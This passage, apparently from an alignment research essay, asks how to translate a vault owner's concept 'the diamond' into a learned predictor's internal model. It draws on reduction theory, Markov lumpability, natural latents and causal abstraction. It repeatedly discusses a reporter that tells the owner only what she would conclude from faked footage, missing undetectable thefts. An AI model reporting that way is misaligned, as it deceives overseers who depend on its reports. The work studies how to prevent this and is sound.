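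| It came from the jeweller. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| It consists of carbon. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| It scratches glass. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| It sparkles. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It weighs two grams. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| It is in one piece. | yes | yes | yes | no |
| No other solid thing can be where it is. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It stays put unless something moves it. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
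| Every part of it, however small, is diamond. | no | no | no | no |
| When it lies still, all its parts lie still. | no | no | no | no |
| **Beliefs that are true** | **8** | **5** | **7** | **7** |

After the swap, the gem is clearly the better candidate. It satisfies eight of the ten beliefs, so it passes a threshold of eight, while the replica fails even a threshold of six. The two false beliefs about solid objects are false of both candidates, so they don't affect the choice. "The diamond" therefore refers to the gem, and the answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" is no.

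Even here, the gem ties with the gem without its outermost atoms, as before. Under Lewis's rule for ties, "the diamond" would therefore refer to nothing in almost any model with atoms in it. Partial reference avoids this problem because "the diamond" can partially refer to both.

After the cut, the tie does matter. If we require eight true beliefs, nothing qualifies, and if we require six, both candidates do. Either way, the owner's question has no answer under Lewis's rule, even though someone has stolen two fifths of her diamond. Under partial reference, "the diamond is in the room" is true of the piece on the pedestal and false of the original carbon as a whole, so neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. A good reporter would say that a 1.2-gram piece is in the room and the rest is not.

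Finding the referent before the theft and then following it doesn't help, because we could follow either the largest piece or all the atoms. The owner never had to choose between these, because she assumed that a diamond stays in one piece. We can ask her which to follow, since she knows what cutting is, but it is harder to ask her about two functions of the atoms that differ in a way she has no words for.

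Near-realization also does little to help against the human simulator. In the earlier example with four cases, the diamond satisfies all of the owner's four beliefs except the one about clean pictures, while the variable for what she would conclude from the video satisfies all four, so the nearest realizer is the wrong one. If we accept anything that satisfies at least three beliefs, five candidates qualify.

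Papineau's test does better. If a clean picture turned out to be a fake, the owner would say that the diamond was gone, not that there had never been a diamond. So her belief about clean pictures belongs in No, and the other three beliefs no longer count against the diamond. But those beliefs fit three candidates: the diamond, her conclusion, and a function that is "gone" when there has been no theft and "there" during an undetectable one. These three never all agree about a clean picture. A reporter that answers only when all the candidates agree could report the thefts that she could have seen for herself, but could never confirm that her diamond is safe.

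## Bridge laws and approximate reduction between theories

Scientists have often had to connect two theories with different vocabularies. Engineers measured the temperature of gases long before anyone could describe a gas as a collection of molecules, and a theory about the masses and speeds of molecules does not contain the word "temperature". If the newer theory can account for what the older one got right, philosophers call the link between them a reduction. The vault's owner is like someone who knows only the older theory, and the predictor's model is like the newer theory. A good account of reduction might therefore settle what makes a translation between the owner's concepts and the predictor's model correct.

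### Nagel's model

In 1949 the American philosopher Ernest Nagel argued that every reduction in science is a logical deduction, and he developed the idea in a book of 1961. As a schema:

new theory + auxiliary assumptions + bridge laws ⊢ old theory

The sign ⊢ means that the left side logically implies the right side. Auxiliary assumptions describe the particular situation, for example that the molecules of a gas bounce off the walls without losing energy. Bridge laws link terms of the old theory to terms of the new one, and a reduction needs them only if the old theory has a term that the new one lacks. According to Palacios's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, this model is appealing because deduction preserves truth. Anyone who accepts everything on the left therefore has to accept the old theory too, and can see why people were right to rely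 on it.

In the vault example, a bridge law is a translation, such as "the diamond is present exactly when a and b differ" for the machine with four variables.

### Temperature and mean kinetic energy

Tešić works through the standard example in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*. A container of volume V holds n molecules of mass m, and angle brackets denote an average over all the molecules.

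1. Pressure p is the force on the wall per unit of area. If the molecules bounce elastically, Newton's laws imply p = (mn/V)⟨vₓ²⟩, where vₓ is a molecule's velocity in the direction of the wall.
2. If no direction is special, ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩, the average of the squared speed.
3. A molecule's kinetic energy E is mv²/2, so pV = (2n/3)⟨E⟩.

There is no temperature in this equation. The bridge law supplies it:

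T = (2/3k)⟨E⟩

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Substituting T for the kinetic energy gives pV = nkT, the Boyle-Charles law, which describes how gases behave in the laboratory.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm day, the mean kinetic energy is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. For 6.02 × 10²³ such molecules in a 25-litre container, the equation in step 3 gives a pressure of about 100,000 pascals, close to the pressure of the air around us.

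Someone who had studied only helium could have identified temperature with the average squared speed, suitably scaled, instead of mean kinetic energy, and got every answer right. The mistake would show up when she put helium next to argon. Tešić imagines two gases on either side of a piston that moves without friction. The molecules knock it back and forth until each gas receives as much energy as it gives away. The two gases then have the same temperature and the same mean kinetic energy, but their mean squared speeds differ. At 300 kelvin, a typical helium atom moves at about 1,370 metres per second and a typical argon atom at about 430.

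The bridge law also fails if we apply it too widely. Nitrogen molecules rotate as well as travel, so at 300 kelvin their total kinetic energy averages about 1.04 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and the formula would give 500 kelvin. For a tank of helium at 300 kelvin in an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, the formula would give 310 kelvin, because the flight adds to the atoms' kinetic energy. We can repair both cases by counting only motion from place to place, relative to the gas as a whole. This repair doesn't work for the electrons that carry current in copper. Quantum mechanics gives them so much kinetic energy, even near absolute zero, that the formula would put them above 30,000 kelvin. The radiation inside an empty oven also has a temperature, though it contains no molecules. Physicists have a more general definition of temperature, based on how the number of microscopic states available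 to a system grows with its energy. For a dilute gas, that definition gives the same temperature as the formula does when it counts only the kinetic energy of molecules travelling from place to place.

### Schaffner's amendment

Even Nagel's favourite examples don't quite fit his schema. Galileo's law implies that a body near the Earth's surface falls with constant acceleration. On Newton's theory, the acceleration grows as the body gets closer to the Earth's centre, by about three parts in 100,000 over a fall of 100 metres. Since the two theories contradict each other, a consistent theory that includes Newton's can imply only an approximation to Galileo's law.

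Kenneth Schaffner amended the model in 1967 by deriving a corrected version of the old theory:

new theory + bridge laws ⊢ corrected old theory

corrected old theory is strongly analogous to old theory

He also required the corrected theory to make more accurate predictions in almost every case, and to explain why the old one was wrong and why it worked as well as it did. Newton's theory meets these conditions for falling bodies. Galileo had ignored the weakening of gravity with height, which hardly mattered because any tower is tiny compared with the 6,400 kilometres to the Earth's centre. Schaffner's own example came from optics, where Augustin Fresnel's laws describe how much light a surface reflects and how much it lets through. Arnold Sommerfeld used James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism to derive slightly different laws with very similar predictions. The bridge law equates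 the "light vector" of the old theory with the electric force in Maxwell's. Myrvold (2024), in *On the Relation of the Laws of Thermodynamics to Statistical Mechanics*, similarly derives analogues of the laws of thermodynamics, rather than the laws themselves, from the statistics of molecules.

Schaffner's corrected theory plays much the same role as the weakened theory that Lewis used to define near-realizers. Lewis weakens the old theory until something fits it, whereas for Schaffner the new theory and the bridge laws determine the correction, so the bridge laws must already be right. Newton's theory would have two corrected versions, because "mass" has two good candidate referents in relativity.

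Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, argue that Nagel's approach is the right analysis of reduction, and that its supposed difficulties either disappear on inspection or are "substantive philosophical questions rather than knock-down arguments". Tešić describes their version in three steps:

1. Use auxiliary assumptions to derive a special version of the new theory, such as the equation for pressure and kinetic energy.
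2. Use bridge laws to replace its terms with terms of the old theory. The result is the corrected old theory.
3. Show that the corrected theory is strongly analogous to the original.

The auxiliary assumptions must use the new theory's concepts and must not imply the old theory by themselves. Critics say that "strong analogy" is too vague, so Dizadji-Bahmani and his co-authors require the corrected theory to share all the essential terms of the original and to fit the evidence at least as well.

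Some structural link of this kind seems necessary. In 1956 John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a new theory reduces an old one if it explains every observation that the old one explained and is more systematic. Palacios objects that meeting this standard doesn't justify any further use of the old theory, and that the standard fits cases where scientists abandoned the old theory, as they did with phlogiston. A predictor could meet the standard for the owner's beliefs just by forecasting the footage better than she can, without any variable for her diamond.

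### Deriving the bridge laws

Nagel required the bridge laws of any interesting reduction to be hypotheses that experiments could confirm or refute. On the usual view, scientists adopt them because the combined theory is simpler than two separate ones. Lewis argued that they sometimes have no choice. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, call such bridge laws "mandatory, not optional", and illustrate the argument with pain:

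1. Pain is the only thing that occupies a certain role, according to everyday psychology.
2. C-fibre firing is the only thing that occupies that role, according to neurophysiology. ("C-fibre firing" stands in for what may be a long technical description.)
3. Therefore pain is C-fibre firing.

We can treat temperature the same way. It is the quantity that becomes equal in two bodies left in contact and that equals pV/nk in a dilute gas. We need the gas law to fix the scale, because the square of temperature also becomes equal in the two bodies. In an ideal monatomic gas, (2/3k)⟨E⟩ has this role, so it is the temperature of that gas.

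In general, the old theory has a postulate T[τ₁, …, τₙ], and its terms τ₁ to τₙ name the members of its only realization. Suppose the new theory implies T[ρ₁, …, ρₙ], where the ρs are names in its own vocabulary. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* calls this the reduction premise. If the new theory also implies that nothing else realizes T, the definitions of the old terms give us the bridge laws:

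ρ₁ = τ₁, …, ρₙ = τₙ

For example, biologists might posit a hormone, a substance of unknown composition that a particular gland secretes and that speeds up a particular reaction. Chemists then find a compound that fits this description. Before they can conclude that it is the hormone, they need to know that nothing else fits, perhaps because the gland secretes nothing else.

In the vault machine, the reduction premise is true for the translation we want, but also for 14 other pairs of functions, including the backwards one, so no bridge law follows. For such cases, Lewis proposes strengthening the new theory until it implies the bridge laws, and he concedes that this amounts to positing them.

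Butterfield and Gomes are optimistic because they have physics in mind, where mathematicians have proved that exactly one thing fits the role of each of several geometrical concepts. They know of Newman's objection, but they think we can be confident that we grasp a property such as the free movement of rigid bodies, because it is close to observation and has many connections with other properties. I find that convincing for rigid bodies, but a function of a few thousand numbers inside a network is not close to anything we observe, and nobody has a uniqueness theorem for it.

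They also describe an objection that they call faithlessness, which a unique definition would not remove. Mathematicians can define the whole numbers as sets in more than one way. On one definition the number 1 is a member of the number 3, and on another it isn't. Neither claim is useful in arithmetic. Similarly, a translation of "diamond" could fit all the owner's beliefs and still have consequences that depend only on how the machine happens to encode things. These consequences are harmless until somebody asks a question whose answer depends on them.

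### One concept, many realizers

Temperature has different realizers in a gas and in radiation, and Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that such cases are a general obstacle to reduction. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To derive the laws of an old theory from a new one, we need bridge laws that link each kind of thing in the old theory to a kind in the new one.
2. Many kinds in the old theory have several quite different realizers. Pain may be one state in a human brain and another in an octopus's.
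3. The link would therefore have to be to a disjunction: "this state, or that one, or …".
4. A disjunction of unrelated states is not a kind that the new theory has laws about.
5. So the link is not a law, and the reduction fails.

The usual answer, which Butterfield and Gomes take from Lewis, is to make each bridge law relative to a kind of system. Pain in humans is one state and pain in molluscs is another, just as temperature in a gas is one quantity and temperature in radiation another. The kind may have to be narrower than a species. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom (2011), in *Marrying the Merits of Nagelian Reduction and Functional Reduction*, reply that such local reductions do not reduce the old theory as a whole and cannot preserve its scientific quality. They propose dividing each functional kind into narrower ones that match physical kinds.

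Neural networks may well need bridge laws that are relative to the situation. A predictor could use some variables for a diamond in daylight and others for a diamond in infrared footage. But once we allow this, we have to say which situations may have their own law. Here are two local bridge laws for the vault machine:

- When the seal is intact, the diamond is present if and only if a and b differ.
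- When the seal is broken, the diamond is present if and only if the camera is sending a recording.

Together they make up the backwards translation, and they fit everything in the owner's theory. If we allow a separate law for each state of the machine, we get the look-up tables of Newman's objection again. Physicists can justify treating gases and radiation separately because they know independently how the two differ. The owner needs a similar reason for treating broken seals separately, other than that doing so makes the owner's beliefs true.

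Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues avoid part of the problem by letting a bridge law state a correlation, without requiring an identity. According to Tešić, they want reduction to establish that two theories are consistent and to let evidence for one count as evidence for the other. It doesn't have to show what the old theory was about. That standard is reasonable for thermodynamics but too weak for the owner. If she would notice every fake, the diamond's presence correlates perfectly with her concluding from the video that it is there. Either could then appear in a bridge law, and she would find out which one the reporter uses only after a thief made a fake she couldn't detect.

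### A new theory with no written laws

All these schemas require the new theory to consist of statements that can serve as premises, but a learned predictor consists of a very long list of numbers and a procedure for using them. Biology raises a similar difficulty. In *Why It Is Time to Move Beyond Nagelian Reduction*, Kaiser grants that Nagel's defenders can answer several of the old objections, but finds his picture of theories and their logical relations "entirely inadequate" to what biologists do. Palacios reports Joshua Rosaler's view that even in physics, reductions normally link models of a single system rather than whole theories, which would make them more like the vault.

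Engineers can't carry out the first of the three steps, deriving a special version of the predictor's theory from its laws, but they can run the predictor. For a single input, the computation is exact and anyone can repeat it. To establish something about all inputs, they would have to run every case, as we did with the machine's ten states, or prove it from an explanation of how the network works, which is what ARC hopes to find. Otherwise they have only a sample, and a generalisation can hold for every case in a sample and still be false.

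The bridge law is easier to apply here than in physics, because it is a function of the network's internal state that a computer can evaluate. Even without written laws, we can also check whether the function preserves how states change from one moment to the next.

The analogy is the hardest step to check. In the earlier four-case example, the owner's belief about clean pictures was closer to being true of her conclusion than of the diamond. A judge who looked only for numerical closeness would therefore link "the diamond is there" to her conclusion, which is the wrong bridge law.

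Schaffner's demand for an explanation of the old theory's errors favors the right bridge law instead. With that law, we can explain that she underestimated undetectable fakes by a factor of ten and that her belief still worked well because such fakes are rare. With the wrong one, she made no mistake, so there is nothing to explain. But this counts against the wrong bridge law only if we already know that she made a mistake, as engineers do when they have staged a theft. In the real vault, the predicted footage is the same whichever bridge law we choose, so better predictions of footage can't decide between them.

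*Against Rigour* (Franklin 2026) argues that philosophers of physics should be content with informal standards for reduction, because pursuing rigour has distracted them from the questions that motivated their work. This may be good advice when the judges can read both theories and compare the results with experiments, as Sommerfeld could. But the owner can't read the predictor's theory, and her informal judgment about the diamond depends on the picture that the thief has faked.

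### A guarantee from shared predictions

One recent result guarantees a translation without comparing written theories. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent must mediate between the observables, meaning that X₁ carries no further information about X₂ once the latent is known. They prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant, meaning that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. They call a latent that meets both conditions natural. Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. It is sufficient because any mediating latent must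 contain all the information that can be determined from each observable alone. Temperature is an approximate example, because any sizeable chunk of a gas reveals it and distant chunks are otherwise nearly independent.

The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. We measure errors in bits of entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin of unknown bias and toss it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. Which side came up more often in one batch is nearly redundant, since the other batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. So the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more frequent side. They point out that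 a natural latent doesn't always exist, and that even when one does, the agents have to work out which words refer to it.

In the vault example, what the guarantee covers depends on the choice of observables. Suppose the owner has two cameras, and a thief who fakes one picture always fakes the other to match. What the cameras show is then a natural latent, because either camera reveals it and it accounts for everything they have in common. The owner's conclusion about the diamond is a function of what they show, so the guarantee covers that conclusion. It doesn't cover the diamond itself, because neither picture reveals an undetectable theft. To cover the diamond, she could replace one camera with a jeweller's inspection, which the thief can't fake, and accept a small error in redundancy. In the four-case example, the video leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is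 there, so the theorem's limit on the uncertainty a translation leaves would be at least 0.16 bits. A translation that reported only what she would conclude from the video would leave 0.08 bits, which is within that limit, but it would miss every undetectable theft.

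## Maps that preserve how states change

Engineers have no written laws for a learned predictor, but they can watch how its state changes. A translation could be a function from the machine's fine-grained states to the coarser states people distinguish, like the earlier loop that turned coordinates into "inside the SmartVault". On this standard, the translation is correct if predicting in the machine's model and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then predicting in the human's model.

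The simplest case is a Markov chain, a system in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Let P(s, t) be the probability that the machine's model moves from fine state s to fine state t, let Q(b, c) be the same for coarse states, and let f be the translation. The requirement is

sum of P(s, t) over all t with f(t) = c equals Q(f(s), c), for every fine state s and coarse state c

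The right side depends only on the coarse state that s belongs to, so all the fine states in a block (those that f sends to the same coarse state) must have the same total probability of moving to each block. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, call such a grouping ordinarily lumpable. A grouping has this property exactly when the coarse states form a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution over fine states.

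### A diamond in one of two cases

Suppose the machine distinguishes four places for the diamond, with these invented probabilities of moving in an hour:

| From | to the locked case | to the unlocked case | to the hall | to outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| locked case | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| unlocked case | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| hall | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The owner distinguishes only two states, "in the vault" for the two cases and "gone" for the hall and outside. "Gone" meets the condition, because a diamond never comes back from either place. "In the vault" doesn't, because the chance of leaving is 0.01 from one case and 0.2 from the other, so no single probability is right for both.

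She could use an average. If we assume a mixture of fine states within each block, the average is Π = APΛ, where each row of A is the assumed mixture for one block and Λ adds up the probabilities of the fine states in each block. The table compares her forecasts with the machine's for two mixtures.

| Probability that the diamond starts in the locked case | Average chance of leaving in the first hour | Owner's forecast that it is still there after ten hours | Machine's forecast |
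|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029 | 0.971¹⁰ = 0.745 | 0.825 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.105 | 0.895¹⁰ = 0.330 | 0.506 |

Both averages are exactly right for the first hour, but after ten hours the owner's forecasts are too low by 8 and 18 percentage points. Diamonds in the unlocked case tend to leave early, so a diamond that is still in the vault is increasingly likely to be in the locked one. In the second row, the chance of leaving within the next hour falls from 10.5 percent to 3 percent over the ten hours. To forecast correctly, she would have to know how long the diamond has been there, but her state "in the vault" doesn't include that. If she assumes the first mixture when the second is right, she is off by 7.6 points after one hour and by 24 after ten.

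Michel and Siegle prove a limit on such errors. They add up the absolute differences between the approximate and true probabilities of all the fine states. After k steps, this total is at most the error in the starting mixture plus k times the largest error that any one block can add in a step. With the first mixture, the coarse model assumes after one hour that the remaining 0.971 still divides nine to one, into 0.874 and 0.097. The true figures are 0.891 and 0.080, so the error in a step is 2 × 0.017, or about 0.034, counting the hall and outside as one state. The limit after ten hours is therefore 0.34, and the actual total is 0.29. This limit grows with every step, but *Bounding the coarse graining error in hidden Markov dynamics* (2011) uses the error in a single step to derive a limit that holds for all later times.

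Requiring an exact match would be a mistake. Only two of the seven ways to divide the four places into two groups are lumpable, and they separate either the locked case or the unlocked case from everything else. A search for an exact two-state translation would therefore miss the owner's concept and might return "in the locked case", so a reporter would tell her that the diamond was gone when it was safe in the unlocked case. Putting all four places into a single block also meets the condition, and so does giving each place its own block. We therefore need to compare approximate maps, and we need a reason to prefer one that keeps the owner's distinctions.

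### Moving a goal to a new ontology

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to find a map that preserves how states change when an agent replaces its own world model. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal. De Blanc rejects avoiding this problem by defining goals in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, because people care about the world and an agent might manipulate its inputs instead of changing the world.

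He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to its next hidden state, and that state produces an observation. For each action x, a matrix T₀ˣ gives the old model's probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A₀ gives its probabilities for observations. T₁ˣ and A₁ do the same for the new model. A map φ assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the old model's states. A second map, φ⁻¹, assigns to each old state a distribution over the new states, though it need not be the inverse of φ. The agent then values each new state at the average value of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns to them.

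De Blanc wants each model to be able to simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. If we translate a new state into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back, we should get what the new model predicts. He therefore chooses the two maps that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D is relative entropy, added up over the states. (His printed formula has an extra map in each of the two terms for observations, which makes the sizes of the matrices disagree. The version here follows his description in words.)

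In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five cells. No exact translation exists, because two neighbouring cells of the new corridor would have to count as one old cell, and a step between them would change nothing in the old model. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best map from ten runs sent each end to the corresponding old end, the second cell to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It sent the middle cell to the old second or third cell with probability about one half each. So the agent still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc notes that translating to the old model and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true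 of the ends, but the middle cell comes back as itself only 28 percent of the time.

Translation is easier in this example than in the vault because the agent can recognise its goal, a place, by sight. Suppose the vault owner's old model has two states, "there", which always produces a picture of the diamond, and "gone", which always produces a picture of an empty pedestal. The new model adds a third state, "stolen, with a perfect fake", which also produces a picture of the diamond. If φ assigns this state to "gone" with probability p, the second term of the objective includes a penalty of log 1/(1 − p). The penalty is zero if φ translates the faked theft as "there" and infinite if φ translates it as "gone". De Blanc was considering an agent that translates its own goals, and that agent's old model did not include theft. If we used his objective to translate the owner's concept, the correct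 translation, "gone", would get the worst possible score.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large ontologies. The method doesn't cover continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors or motors change. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Feedback from someone with fewer concepts

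Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from the mistakes that a human evaluator makes. They imagine that she thinks in terms of features, such as "the diamond is in the vault". For each complete history ξ, a list of numbers λ(ξ) gives how strongly each feature is really present. For each observation o, another list ε(o) gives how strongly she believes each feature to be present. If R gives the value she attaches to each feature, then

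value of a history = Σ λ(ξ) × R, and her feedback = Σ ε(o) × R

with both sums over her features. The aim is to work out the true values from the feedback. An AI with a richer ontology has its own features, and we can write λ′(ξ) for their strengths in a history and ε′(o) for her beliefs expressed in the AI's features. A linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ, meaning one that takes weighted sums, such that

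Ψ(λ′(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every history ξ

It is belief-compatible if also Ψ(ε′(o)) = ε(o) for every observation o.

A morphism goes in the opposite direction and translates values instead of features. It is a linear function that turns any allowed set of values for the human's features into an allowed set for the AI's features, without changing the value of any history or the feedback on any observation. Lang and Forré prove that a belief-compatible translation always provides a morphism. They also prove that if a morphism exists and the AI's version is "complete", then any values for the AI's features that reproduce the human's feedback give every history its true value. Completeness means that the feedback determines the value of every history. The AI's version is complete if, for example, its feature strengths for every history are a weighted sum of the human's beliefs about various observations.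 These results hold even if nobody knows the translation or the list of human features.

We can apply this to the earlier table by taking its four places as the AI's features. The owner rates a video 1 if she concludes that the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise.

| Video | Where she thinks the diamond is | Where it is | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| real picture of the locked case | locked case | locked case | 1 |
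| real picture of the unlocked case | unlocked case | unlocked case | 1 |
| thief in the hall with the diamond | hall | hall | 0 |
| thief driving away with the diamond | outside | outside | 0 |
| faked picture of the locked case | locked case | outside | 1 |

If we match the ratings with what she believed, the only values that fit are 1 for each case and 0 for the hall and outside. The history behind the fake then gets 0, although she rated the video 1. If we match the ratings with what really happened, "outside" gets 0 from one video and 1 from another, and the best compromise is one half. So the variable for what she would conclude, the diamond's most dangerous rival, is useful here because we can correct for it. The translation adds the strengths of the two cases, so it is the same grouping that failed the lumpability test. Lang and Forré don't require the human's features to have dynamics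 of their own.

Without the fourth video, the value of "outside" could be any number. Lang and Forré have a similar example in which an evaluator rates four pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. Her feedback is then equally consistent with the right scoring rule and with one that rewards security flaws. If she also rates a fifth piece of code and notices a flaw in it, her feedback no longer fits the wrong rule, even though she still overlooks the first flaw. Likewise, an evaluator has to recognise some thefts, but not all of them.

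All of this depends on knowing ε′, which describes her beliefs in the AI's terms. If engineers think she saw through the fake, and she never rated a theft she recognised, they will conclude that she wants the diamond outside. Lang and Forré call finding ε′ the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest using the AI's own reading of an observation when she merely lacks information, prompting the AI to think like a human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. Their evidence that a linear translation exists comes from sparse autoencoders, which map a network's internal state linearly to features that people can interpret. The theory requires exact matches, and they leave an approximate version and experiments to future work.

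### What is fixed and what the designer chooses

These maps escape Newman's objection only where something outside them determines what they must match. Lumpability alone determines very little, because the condition stays the same if we swap the names "in the vault" and "gone". The machine's transition probabilities are given, but the designer chooses the number of blocks and the mixture to average over.

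De Blanc fixes the actions and observations, which he treats as properties of the agent's body. Otherwise, his translation with left and right swapped throughout would fit equally well, and the agent would walk to the wrong end of the corridor. The designer still chooses how to measure the mismatch and how to weight its parts. The objective has separate terms for each action, so an action given two names would count twice.

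Lang and Forré constrain the translation more, because both sets of features describe the same histories and the same observations. A linear translation has to be right about each history, so we can't rearrange the histories to make it fit. But if the AI has so many features that the lists of feature strengths for different histories are linearly independent (no history's list is a weighted sum of the others), some linear function will match whatever values we choose, and the requirement rules nothing out. The designer also chooses which values to allow. In one of their examples, a hand in a two-by-two grid presses a button, and the evaluator watches from below. She ignores the orientation of the grid, so she needs only 11 features where the AI has 80. If the designer allows only values that stay the same when the grid is turned or reflected, her feedback determines them. Otherwise, her feedback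 also fits a rule that rewards pressing in one position and punishes it in the mirror image, because she can't see the difference.

They also mention a trivial choice, a model whose only feature is "goodness". It always fits the values and the feedback, but only someone who already knows the values could write it down. The more serious gap is that they take λ as given. For the owner's concept, λ records whether her diamond is really in the vault in each of the machine's histories, which is what a standard is supposed to define. Their theorems describe when feedback can recover the correct translation, but they assume that a correct translation exists.

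## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

If we only watch a network run, we can't always tell a variable apart from others that change along with it. But engineers can set a network's internal values and let the rest of the computation continue. A causal role is a stricter standard than a correlational one because it also covers what would happen if somebody changed the variable.

The example of the lock and the alarm illustrates the difference. The second machine's best candidate for "the diamond is gone" was a variable Y. The machine also had a variable P for whether the alarm system had alerted the police, which happens exactly when the alarm sounds. The alarm sounds 8 percent of the time overall. The table compares the probability that it sounds when we observe that a variable has the value "gone" ("alerted" for P) with the probability when we set the variable to that value.

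| Probability that the alarm sounds | Owner's "gone" | Y | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| if we observe the value | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| if we set the value | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Setting P does not affect the alarm, because the alarm causes the call to the police. Setting Y affects the alarm, but less than the owner expects. Forcing Y to "gone" does not change the lock, which is usually intact, so the probability of an alarm is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.35.

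### Causal models and exact transformations

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of its parents. These models contain no probabilities, so once we know the inputs, we can run the model by computing the other variables in order. The simplest kind of intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant.

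Suppose we have a detailed low-level model L, such as a network, and a coarser high-level model H, such as the owner's picture of her vault. We need two maps. The first, τ, translates complete states of L into states of H, and the second, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)), for every low-level intervention i that ω covers

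Causal abstraction requires that running the low-level model under an intervention and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the high-level model. If the machine's variables describe atoms, we could set them so that the diamond's atoms are outside the building, run the machine's model and translate the outcome. The result should match what the owner's model gives when we set her diamond to "gone".

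This extends the requirement on maps between Markov chains to cases where someone intervenes on the system. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) treat an equation of this form as the fundamental rule of abstraction and derive several published definitions from it. They also note that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which purpose.

An exact transformation can still be hard to interpret, since τ may mix all the low-level variables together. A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, no two groups overlap, and a separate map turns each group's values into values of its high-level variable. Some low-level variables may belong to no group. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) show in *Causal Abstraction* that we can always break a constructive abstraction down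 into dropping some variables, merging others, and then merging some of their values.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example based on a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning. Someone sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the relation between the shapes (same or different) is also the relation between the faces. An obvious method has two steps, which we can write as a high-level model with binary inputs A₁ to A₄:

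- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄. Otherwise they are 0.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

The low-level model is a network with four inputs, two layers of four hidden values, and one output. With ReLU(n) standing for the larger of n and 0, its weights amount to these formulas:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄
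- y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

(One online copy of the paper has 0.99 without the minus sign for the last two weights. With that sign, the network would give 1.98 for two unequal pairs, which is the wrong answer. The longer version of the example in *Causal Abstraction* subtracts these terms.)

Each input Aᵢ corresponds to xᵢ. B₁ corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together, and is 1 if they are equal. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. C corresponds to y, and is 1 if y is not above 0. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the high-level model.

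In an interchange intervention, we run the network on one input, the base, but replace some of its internal values with those from another input, the source. For example, if the base is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the source is (1, 1, 0, 1), we can replace the base's value of B₂ with the source's.

| Run | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
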